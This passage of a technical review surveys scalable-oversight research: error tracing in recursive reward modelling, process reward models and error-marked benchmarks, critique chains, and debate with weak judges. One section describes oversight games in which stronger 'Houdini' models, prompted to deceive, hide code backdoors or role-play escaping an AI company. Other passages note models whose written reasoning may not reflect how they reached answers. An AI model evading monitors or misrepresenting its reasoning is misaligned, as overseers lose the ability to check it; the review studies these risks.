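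Adding more judges does not restore the missing information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves this for a stack of supervisors in which each sees only what the layer below passes on. What supervisor $i+1$ observes is a function of what supervisor $i$ observed, so a later supervisor cannot draw a distinction that was absent from an earlier one's input. For example, a person who reads only the helper's review cannot notice omitted data that the review doesn't mention. In recursive reward modelling, the person may also open the paper under review, so the result applies only to the extent that they rely on the helper. They will presumably rely on it most at the highest levels, where the work is hardest to read.

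### The arithmetic of a chain

Take five levels, and assume that each is right 95% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that one error anywhere spoils the final result. The chance that all five hold is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

so the chain fails about 23% of the time. When it does fail, the chance that any particular level was wrong is

$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.95^5} \approx 0.221$$

The failure raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 22% at every level, so the overseer barely learns where to look. The five probabilities add up to more than 100% because two levels can be wrong at once, though in about 90% of failures only one is. An overseer who could check levels perfectly, one after another, would need about three checks on average to find a faulty one.

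The assumptions matter a good deal, as these variations show:

| Chain of five levels | Chance that the chain holds | Chance that a given level was wrong, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, each right 95% of the time | 77% | 22% |
| The same, but one level is right only 80% of the time | 65% | 57% for the weak level, 14% for each other |
| The same as the first, with a checker that repairs four in five errors at each level | 95% | 20% |
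| Copies of one model that always err together | 95% | 100% |

The second row suggests that developers can make failures easier to trace, with little effort, by measuring each level's error rate in advance. The overseer then knows which level to examine first. In the third row, the checkers make failures much rarer, but the remaining ones are no easier to trace. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) gives the same product formula for chains of small language models. It adds that correcting stages can keep the total error bounded however long the chain grows, provided each correcting stage makes fewer errors than have built up in the stretch it corrects.

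The last row is an extreme case, but Leike and colleagues suggest that the agents at different levels might share parameters or even be copies of one model. Such a chain fails less often than five independent levels would. However, because its levels share the same errors, there is never any disagreement between them to reveal a failure, and repairing one level leaves the others wrong.

### Nested oversight as a series of games

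The studies below each test a single link between levels, or something that resembles one. None trains a full sequence of agents and reward models in which each level helps people judge the next.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how a whole chain might perform. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to escape it. Language models played four such games: debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, hiding and spotting backdoors in code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, which they measured using a public ranking of chatbots.

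In their nested version, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the steps' chances:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

where $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in game $j$. Extra steps make each game easier but add another that can be lost. Suppose the target model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the players are equally able. A single step is then an even match, won 50% of the time. With two steps the Guard wins each game 76% of the time, and both 58% of the time. A third step brings the total back down to 56%. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

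A second level can make oversight more reliable, but it also gives the overseer another place to search for the cause of a failure. In the favourable example, when the chain fails, each of the two steps has a 57% chance of having failed.

For a 400-point gap in the real games, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure makes oversight look more effective than it is, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates fall as the gap widens. They ran only single steps, and they warn that dependence between steps in a real chain "could compound or attenuate errors". The Houdinis also acted deceptively because they were prompted to, and no step trained a reward model.

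### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which judgements passed from one level to the next. They recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two such answers, with the working, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. A third-stage participant saw both answers and two critiques of them, and wrote a critique of the critiques.

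On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. A further level on top reached 94%. Since each level uses the work of those below, Wen and colleagues also compared it with simply collecting more judgements at a lower level and taking a majority vote. The middle and last columns here represent roughly equal effort:

| Questions | One direct answer | Majority vote of critiques | Critique of critiques |
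|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service examination | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, and even the largest advantage over voting is less than three questions. Most of the improvement over a single answer seems to come from having more people look at the problem. The results were similarly mixed when participants judged AI-written critiques on questions that were hard for them. Adding a third order of critique lowered human accuracy in three of the four tests and raised it in one.

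The most informative result for tracing errors comes from models criticising their own work. Wen and colleagues sorted the cases by how many of the two answers given to the critic were right. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 98% of the time when both were right, 56% when one was right, and 1% when both were wrong. Its accuracy after two wrong answers stayed below 2% at the next two levels. Gemma2 9B gave the right answer after two wrong ones 14% of the time at first, but less than 3% of the time by the third level.

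This is partly because hard questions are more likely to produce two wrong answers. The models were also small ones from 2024, and current models may well recover more often. But the pattern is bad for a recursive system, because a shared error passed upwards almost untouched and the critics above endorsed it. An overseer tracing the failure would find critics agreeing on the wrong answer. The experiment also doesn't show how often a critic who chose the right answer had found the real flaw in the wrong one, because Wen and colleagues scored only the answers.

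### Checking whether a named flaw exists

Critiques make a better record than bare scores only if the flaws they name are real. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics also invent problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how training can leave room for this. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward depended only on the format of its report and on how close its score came to an expert's score $s$:

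$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Suppose a proof deserves 0 because line 4 divides by zero. A verifier that gives it 0 but places the error in line 2, which is correct, still earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the named problems exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. Its grade then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

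$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis that the meta-verifier grades 0 now earns nothing, even if its score is right. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly. *CAPE* (2025), which uses the same three-part reward, reports that invented flaws fell from 19% to 4%.

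In its last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without people:

1. The verifier produced several independent analyses of each proof.
2. Several meta-verifications checked each analysis that reported a problem, and a majority decided whether it was valid.
3. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score.
4. If no analysis found a valid problem, the proof received 1. The procedure discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

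These labels were then used to train the next verifier, so this system comes closest of these to a recursive level in real use. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. The record is unusually useful when a low score is disputed, because an overseer can read the alleged flaw and see how many meta-verifications confirmed it. It is much less useful for a flawed proof wrongly scored 1. Meta-verification only reviews flaws that a verifier has named, so if every analysis misses a flaw, there is nothing to review and the next verifier is trained to treat the proof as sound.

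Mathematics may also be the easy case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. With only two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, a person preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. The model chose the same account but said that both were accurate and praised the structure of the one it chose. The researchers found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models of the time.

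They then asked three models to judge critiques directly, as a meta-verifier would. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. The same models reached 92%, 86% and 73% when they compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique. The sample is small, and none of the models had been trained as a meta-verifier, but the results give little support to the idea that any capable model can easily judge a critique. To reduce the need for human critiques, the researchers trained a meta reward model on a small number of them and used it to score the rest.

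A larger comparison, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), broke human explanations into separate reasons and measured what share of them each of 19 models also gave. Even the best models matched only around 40%. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right one of two sets of advertisements. Human experts had given four reasons, including that the losing set broke a length limit. o3 gave three of the four. o3-mini gave none, and instead favoured the winner for its emoji and its own claim to be short enough. A reason that the experts left out can still be valid, so a low match does not always mean bad reasoning. But if o3-mini's verdicts were used to train the next model, its scores would look as good as o3's in this case while rewarding different qualities.

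One remedy is to make the critic supply evidence that the next level can test. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a critique counts as valid only if a verifier with a limited budget upholds a specific piece of evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) goes further by scoring verifiers on whether they identified the first fatal error in a proof and whether they raised false alarms. This scoring requires someone to mark the real errors beforehand.

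### Repairing the sub-task that failed

Researchers have successfully traced failures through a decomposed system, though in a much simpler setting. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Ought broke questions about scientific papers into sub-tasks for language models and logged every input and output. When an answer was wrong, they looked for the sub-task that caused the error, repaired that sub-task and ran the system again.

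One task was to report how well participants in a medical trial had kept to their treatment. The initial system used one stage to select a paragraph from the trial's paper and a second to write an answer from it. It was right 53% of the time. In 51 cases it wrongly answered that the paper did not mention this. According to the logs, the selection stage had picked a paragraph without the answer in all 51.

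To test this diagnosis, Reppert and colleagues replaced the selection stage with an oracle that always supplied the right passages, and accuracy rose to 77%. This is the counterfactual test from the definition of a decisive error, applied to a component instead of a single step. If these figures all refer to the same 135 test answers, as the percentages suggest, the oracle fixed about 32 answers on balance, well short of 51. In many of the other cases, the writing stage would presumably have failed even with the right passage, a second problem that the selection error had hidden.

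They improved both stages, and accuracy reached 70%. It rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The team could also use the logs to explain success. They had built two new methods for deciding whether a trial had used a placebo at all, one based on the groups in the trial and one that checked every paragraph, and they found from the logs that almost all the improvement came from checking every paragraph.

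Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer to compare against and could read each sub-task's output in plain language. They did not train one level on another's judgements, so the cause of an error could not be hidden in a reward model's weights. Their results are a good reason to keep the helpers' reports in recursive reward modelling, but they do not show that the reports would be enough to trace an error.

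Two studies from autumn 2026 do train models across levels. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) examines the effects of training a model on another model's judgements of scientific papers, a danger its researchers call "scientific-judgment collapse". They trained a small Llama model on official reviews from a machine-learning conference and had it write synthetic reviews. They then trained a second generation of reviewers on mixtures of these and the following year's official reviews, in different proportions. Every second-generation reviewer started from the same model and used the same settings, so the researchers can trace differences between reviewers to the share of synthetic reviews. Some official reviewers may have used AI themselves, so even the mixture with no synthetic reviews may contain some machine judgement. The models learned by imitating reviews, without a reward model.

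*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes closer to the recursive structure. A single model learns to divide a task, solve the parts and evaluate the solutions, and the researchers found that each ability needs its own training signal. The model is rewarded for dividing the task according to how much of the verified task the division covers, and its evaluations have to rank attempts in line with verified outcomes. Separate signals should also help trace failures, since a low coverage reward points to the division of the task and a poor ranking points to the evaluation. But both signals depend on outcomes that someone can verify. For the tasks Leike and colleagues had in mind, they would have to come from the same helpers and reward models that the overseer is trying to check.

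## Tests of process supervision on solutions with marked errors

Process supervision scores each step of a solution, so a low score points to a particular step. To measure how often that step contains a real error, researchers use solutions, mostly in mathematics, in which experts have marked the errors.

### Building a process reward model

A process reward model is a model trained to score the steps of a solution. Its developers first divide solutions into steps, usually at blank lines. Each label applies to a whole step, so longer steps locate errors less precisely. Some of the models that write solutions leave a blank line after every equation, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to redivide every solution into more even steps, and removed any solution whose final answer changed when it was redivided.

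People then label the steps, often stopping at the first mistake because it is unclear what "correct" means after that. If step 4 gives $x=2$ when $x$ is really 3, step 5 may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. Developers treat every step before the first error as correct, and either mark the later ones wrong or leave them out of the training data.

Finally, the developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it to match the labels. For a problem $P$ and the steps $s_1,\dots,s_t$ written so far, the score of step $t$ is

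$$r_t=R(P,s_1,\dots,s_t),\qquad 0<r_t<1$$

The first step whose score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5, is the model's estimate of where the solution goes wrong.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Because human labels are expensive, many developers produce labels automatically. They give a model, called the completer, the problem and the first $t$ steps, and have it finish the solution $K$ times, often eight. Let $a_k$ be the final answer of continuation $k$ and $a^*$ the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the two usual labels:

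$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_k=a^*],\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_k \mathbf 1[a_k=a^*]$$

A step's soft label is the fraction of its continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how some developers save computation by using binary search to look for the first step labelled 0.

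Both labels measure whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ=\cos 568^\circ$. The answer is 152, but a Qwen model answered 28 because its third step used the false rule $\cos\theta=\cos(180^\circ-\theta)$. The steps below are from that solution, but the counts are invented to show what a strong completer and a weak one might do with it.

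| Step | What it does | True label | Right answers out of 8, strong completer | Right answers out of 8, weak completer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that cosine repeats every 360° | Correct | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | Subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208° | Correct | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Uses the false rule to get cos(−28°) | Wrong | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Rewrites this as cos 28° | Follows from step 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Answers 28 | Follows from step 3 | 0 | 0 |

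Under the hard label, the error is at the first step labelled zero. With the strong completer, that is step 5, because some of its continuations go back and correct the false rule. With the weak completer, it is step 2, which is the correct location, but only because the model is too poor at trigonometry to finish the problem from there.

Such mislabelling can be common. If a completer solves a hard problem 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.95^8\approx 0.66$, and the correct step gets the label "wrong". If it repairs a certain mistake 25% of the time, all eight fail with probability $0.75^8\approx 0.10$, so the mistake passes as correct 90% of the time.

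Requiring at least four successes would mark step 3 as wrong in the strong completer's column, but it would also mark more correct steps as wrong on hard problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried a range of thresholds and found that stricter ones made the trained models worse at finding errors.

Both kinds of mislabelling occur in practice. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four small models label the ProcessBench solutions by sampling and compared the results with the experts' labels. Labels came too early mostly on questions the completer could rarely answer, and tended to come slightly too late on questions it usually answered correctly. They therefore trained only on questions the completer could answer reasonably often, and softened the labels on the two steps before the apparent error.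 They also divided each success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question, so that a weak completer's failures counted for less. These changes raised the trained model's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

AI judges can also label each step, but their labels can differ. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) compared two judges on more than 60,000 steps from competition problems. GPT-5-mini labelled 19.2% of the steps wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 10.1% wrong.

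### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models. The problems come from four collections: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly olympiad problems). The model being tested must identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none.

At least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution and could consult a reference solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution from the test if five experts were not enough, which removed about 30% of solutions. Locating an error is evidently hard for people too, since the first three experts agreed 67% of the time on flawed GSM8K solutions and only 48% of the time on flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

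If $a$ is a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and $c$ its accuracy on sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

The score penalises a model that rarely flags errors. One small Qwen model accepted every correct GSM8K solution but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, so it scored 26.8.

In the original tests, general models were prompted to look for errors. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four collections, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. The best existing process reward model averaged 42.1, falling from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues suspected that training on automatic labels caused the low scores, because a model they trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5.

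Zhang and colleagues then compared the sources of labels directly:

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |

The AI judge and the sampling method labelled the same solutions, so the difference in their results comes from the labels. The human labels cover different solutions, which makes that comparison less controlled, but they gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Sampling did best on the easy problems and worst on the hardest, as expected, since it relies on the completer's ability. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low ProcessBench scores for a model trained on automatic labels.

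Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the judge and the sampling method agreed about where the error was, which left about 40%. Training on these alone worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. They then used more data filtered this way to train a 72-billion-parameter model that scored 78.3, the best result for an open process reward model at the time.

By November 2026 much smaller models were coming close to this. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a model with 14 billion parameters. Before judging a step, the model reads the whole solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. The checker put the first error in the wrong place in 38% of cases when it could not see the later steps, and in 16% when it could. Some of the wrongly blamed steps were detours that later reasoning justified. This agrees with the proof by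 Wang and colleagues that looking only at earlier steps is not always enough to judge a step. o1-mini still has the highest score in the GPRM comparison, at 87.9, but the comparison included no frontier model from 2026.

A high score on ProcessBench does not guarantee that a model can check more advanced work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

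GPT-5 did best, scoring 89.5 at deciding whether a solution was entirely correct but 69.7 at finding the first error. The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 85.5 and 52.5. Guessing explains some of the difference, since a random verdict is right half the time but a random choice among about nine steps rarely finds the error. Still, an overseer who knew only the verdict scores would expect both models to be much better at locating errors than they are.

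### Whether the judge found the real flaw

Recchia and colleagues argue in *FindTheFlaws* that scoring a judge's verdicts is not enough, because a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail on the next wrong answer. If researchers do not check what a judge objects to, they have less reason to expect its accuracy to last as problems get harder. They also cannot tell whether a protocol finds genuine errors or persuades the judge with bad arguments that happen to favour the right side.

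Accurate error labels are expensive, which is one reason why such checks are rare. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets to make them possible:

- **Adversarial MedQA** has medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians assessed each of its answers, spending a median of 29 minutes on a question. The researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer.
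- **Modified TheoremQA** has university-level mathematics and science solutions into which GPT-4 inserted errors. The researchers then checked the errors by hand.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has graduate-level science questions with deceptive solutions. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.
- **Python650** has programs with and without bugs, and arguments about whether each program works. Half come from cases in which GPT-4 had failed to notice a bug.
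- **CELS** has arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammatical rules. At least two people with relevant expertise reviewed every sentence.

A model being tested first says whether a solution, argument or sentence is flawed and then describes the flaw. A Claude model compares the description with the expert's. These are the best results in the version published in 2026, which tested models from 2024 and 2025:

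| Task | Best verdict score ($F_1$) | Best share of real flaws identified | Human experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate science | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| University mathematics and science | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The middle columns use different measures, and the best model may differ between them, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Comparing models is more informative. On the graduate science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the flaw, which someone choosing a judge by its verdicts would have missed.

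Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as the first error. To estimate this for the science questions, Recchia and colleagues showed o3 a correct solution next to the flawed one. With this help, o3 agreed with the experts on the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without it. The human figures also vary in quality, since the medical one comes from a single clinician.

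*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, makes a more direct comparison by scoring the same judgements on proofs twice, once for the verdict alone and once for the verdict and the reasons. GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.0 to 64.9 when reasons counted, and all of the drop came from invalid proofs. It rejected 73% of these but identified the real problem in only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections missed the real problem. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs, but over 90% of those rejections were for the right reason. An overseer might prefer GPT-5.5 for screening proofs and still trust a particular objection more if it came from Claude Opus 4.8.

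For *AdvancedMathBench*, experts read each proof to the end and marked recoverable errors separately from the first fatal one. The paper explains that model-written proofs often contain a slip in notation before the mistake that invalidates them, and correcting the slip would not make the proof valid. ProcessBench scores do not separate these two kinds of error, so a high score could partly reflect skill at finding slips that do not matter.

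### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Checking only the final answer misses errors that do not change it. Uesato and colleagues raised this concern in 2022 when they compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in mathematical word problems. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, process supervision might catch errors that training on outcomes overlooks.

Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and the experts counted a missing justification as an error. Still, on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four collections, 259 of the 500 solutions that a check of final answers would have approved contained a mistake.

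Many process reward models miss errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested about a dozen models on ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Apart from their own two, every model found the wrong step less than half the time on average, and a well-known model trained on sampled continuations found it in 14% of cases. Training on sampled continuations encourages these misses, because a continuation that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a success. Four of the models gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the final answer, so these models had drifted towards outcome supervision, though they still scored every step. An overseer relying on their scores would often look for the error at the end of the solution, wherever it actually was.

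People also find it difficult to identify errors in arguments. Recchia and colleagues selected 294 arguments about code that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed its faults. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that models in pilot debates reached correct answers to mathematical problems through illogical reasoning. To find out whether the models were remembering published answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The models, most obviously Qwen, still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The researchers conclude that refuting a step of such a solution gives little evidence about whether its answer is wrong. They don't report how often this happened.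 Memory may still play some part, because a new problem can resemble an old one.

Neither definition of the responsible step covers solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step, since both definitions start from a failed run. The faulty step still matters because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer to the next problem, or to a question whose answer nobody can check.

### Faults without a faulty step

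A missing case is hard to label because it has no step of its own. For example, a proof that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$ might deal correctly with even $n$, say nothing about odd $n$, and conclude that the claim holds for all $n$. A grader who has to label a step would most likely choose the conclusion, but a developer who rewrote the conclusion would still have to supply the argument for odd $n$. A grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lists missing cases and a flawed overall strategy as grounds for rejecting a proof, but also requires the grader to quote the passage where the error occurs.

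Every step can also look sound when the overall plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that in medical reasoning, statements may be plausible in isolation even though an earlier decision has misdirected the diagnosis. With DeepSeek-V3.2, their method located 81% of first errors in grade-school mathematics but 42% in medical reasoning, where the researchers had inserted the errors. It also wrongly found fault with about half of the sound medical solutions. Labels from sampled continuations may have an advantage here, because a hopeless plan should lower the success rate even when every statement is true. But a false statement can also lower the success rate, so a low rate would not show which of the two was the cause.

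Step labels also apply only to the written text. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model asked which word is most likely to come next in a document. The model may have a good answer based on many small statistical patterns that it cannot put into words, but find a different answer easier to defend. The reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. The nonsensical steps that Elasky and colleagues found may be a similar case, because something other than the written argument seems to have led to the correct answers. If so, a label on a bad step correctly identifies an error in the text, but training the model to avoid that step might change only what it writes.

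## Debate experiments that separate judge errors from debater errors

In a debate, a proposer gives an answer, a critic looks for a faulty step in it, and a judge decides whether to believe the critic. A wrong verdict can come from an error by any of the three. Counting how often the judge is right does not show which one was at fault. Researchers also need to know whether the answer was correct and which position the critic took.

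The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, supply both. The proposer writes an answer and defends it. The critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. Tests show who was right, so every wrong verdict belongs to one of four groups:

| Answer | Critic | Judge | Who failed |
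|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees | Accepts | The proposer made an error that the critic and the judge both missed |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Accepts | The proposer made an error, and the judge overruled a critic who was right to disagree |
| Right | Disagrees | Rejects | The critic objected wrongly, and the judge believed it |
| Right | Agrees | Rejects | The judge alone |

This sorting uses only the critic's position, so unless the errors in the answer are marked, a critic who rejects a wrong answer because of an invented flaw still counts as right.

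### When a critic improves the verdict

The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

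Debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three debater-judge pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge alone is right | Critic is right | Judge is right after debate | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 89% | 88% | +14.0 |
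| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 91% | 92% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 78% | 81% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83% | 80% | 83% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 76% | 78% | −0.2 |

Elasky and colleagues propose two diagnostics to explain the split. One is whether the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone. In the three successful pairings, the critic was right 11 to 15 percentage points more often than the judge. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage is not enough for a pairing to succeed.

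The other diagnostic is whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Claude Opus labelled samples of the transcripts for whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% when a critic took part. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. No person reviewed these labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

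Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. The researchers describe these results as a failure to use the critic's signal. But the gpt-oss critic was right slightly less often than the judge alone, so a judge that believed it would have done no better than without it. Testing a strong critic with a judge that does not check, and a weak critic with one that does, would separate the two explanations. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and five pairings are too few to rule out some other difference as the cause. Elasky and colleagues later reported that the same three pairings improved on mathematics.

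In one follow-up, the researchers isolated the judge's effect more cleanly by keeping every answer and speech from the larger Qwen pairing and changing only the judge, from the 35-billion-parameter model to the 122-billion-parameter debater model. The score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. The judge's weakness had evidently caused many of the errors under consultancy, but few of those that remained after debate. However, the new judge was the same model as the critic, so it may have overlooked the same flaws.

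Some of debate's original gain over consultancy came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the answer. When the researchers removed this advice, the 35-billion-parameter judge improved from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy and barely changed after debate, which cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. A shorter prompt could therefore prevent many of this judge's original errors, which an overseer might have blamed on the model itself. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse.

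### Worked cases

In one contest problem, a program receives two numbers, $n$ and $s$, and must build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible if $s$ was less than $n$. This check is too weak because the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, filled a table with ticks and accepted the program.

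In the debate, the critic argued from the smallest possible sum. The judge recalculated this bound and tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, an input neither debater had tested. A three-node tree has a sum of at least $3+1+1=5$, so the request is impossible, but the program's check accepts it. The judge rejected the program. The transcript shows which line is faulty, but not whether that line was the decisive error. The program failed six of ten hidden tests, and only rerunning them with the check corrected would show how many of those failures the faulty check caused.

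The judge failed in another case, where the program should have printed 1 for $n=0$ but printed 4. The critic pointed to this input in its last speech, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for $n=0$ and printed 1, but no such rule existed. It had answered an earlier version of the critic's argument, and it gave its verdict with a confidence of 0.99. An overseer can find both the proposer's bug and the judge's dismissal of a correct warning about it in the transcript. The critic's mistake about the output may have made the warning easier to dismiss, but running the program once with $n=0$ would have revealed the bug.

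*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also includes cases in which the proposer was right. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the correct grid, which matched the proposer's, but then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. When the proposer quoted the row back, the critic repeated the mistake. In a programming problem, the critic traced correct code but skipped a line that updates a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. In a third case, both debaters correctly approved a program, but the judge overruled them because it thought a line would overwrite the end of a list. The line above prevented that.

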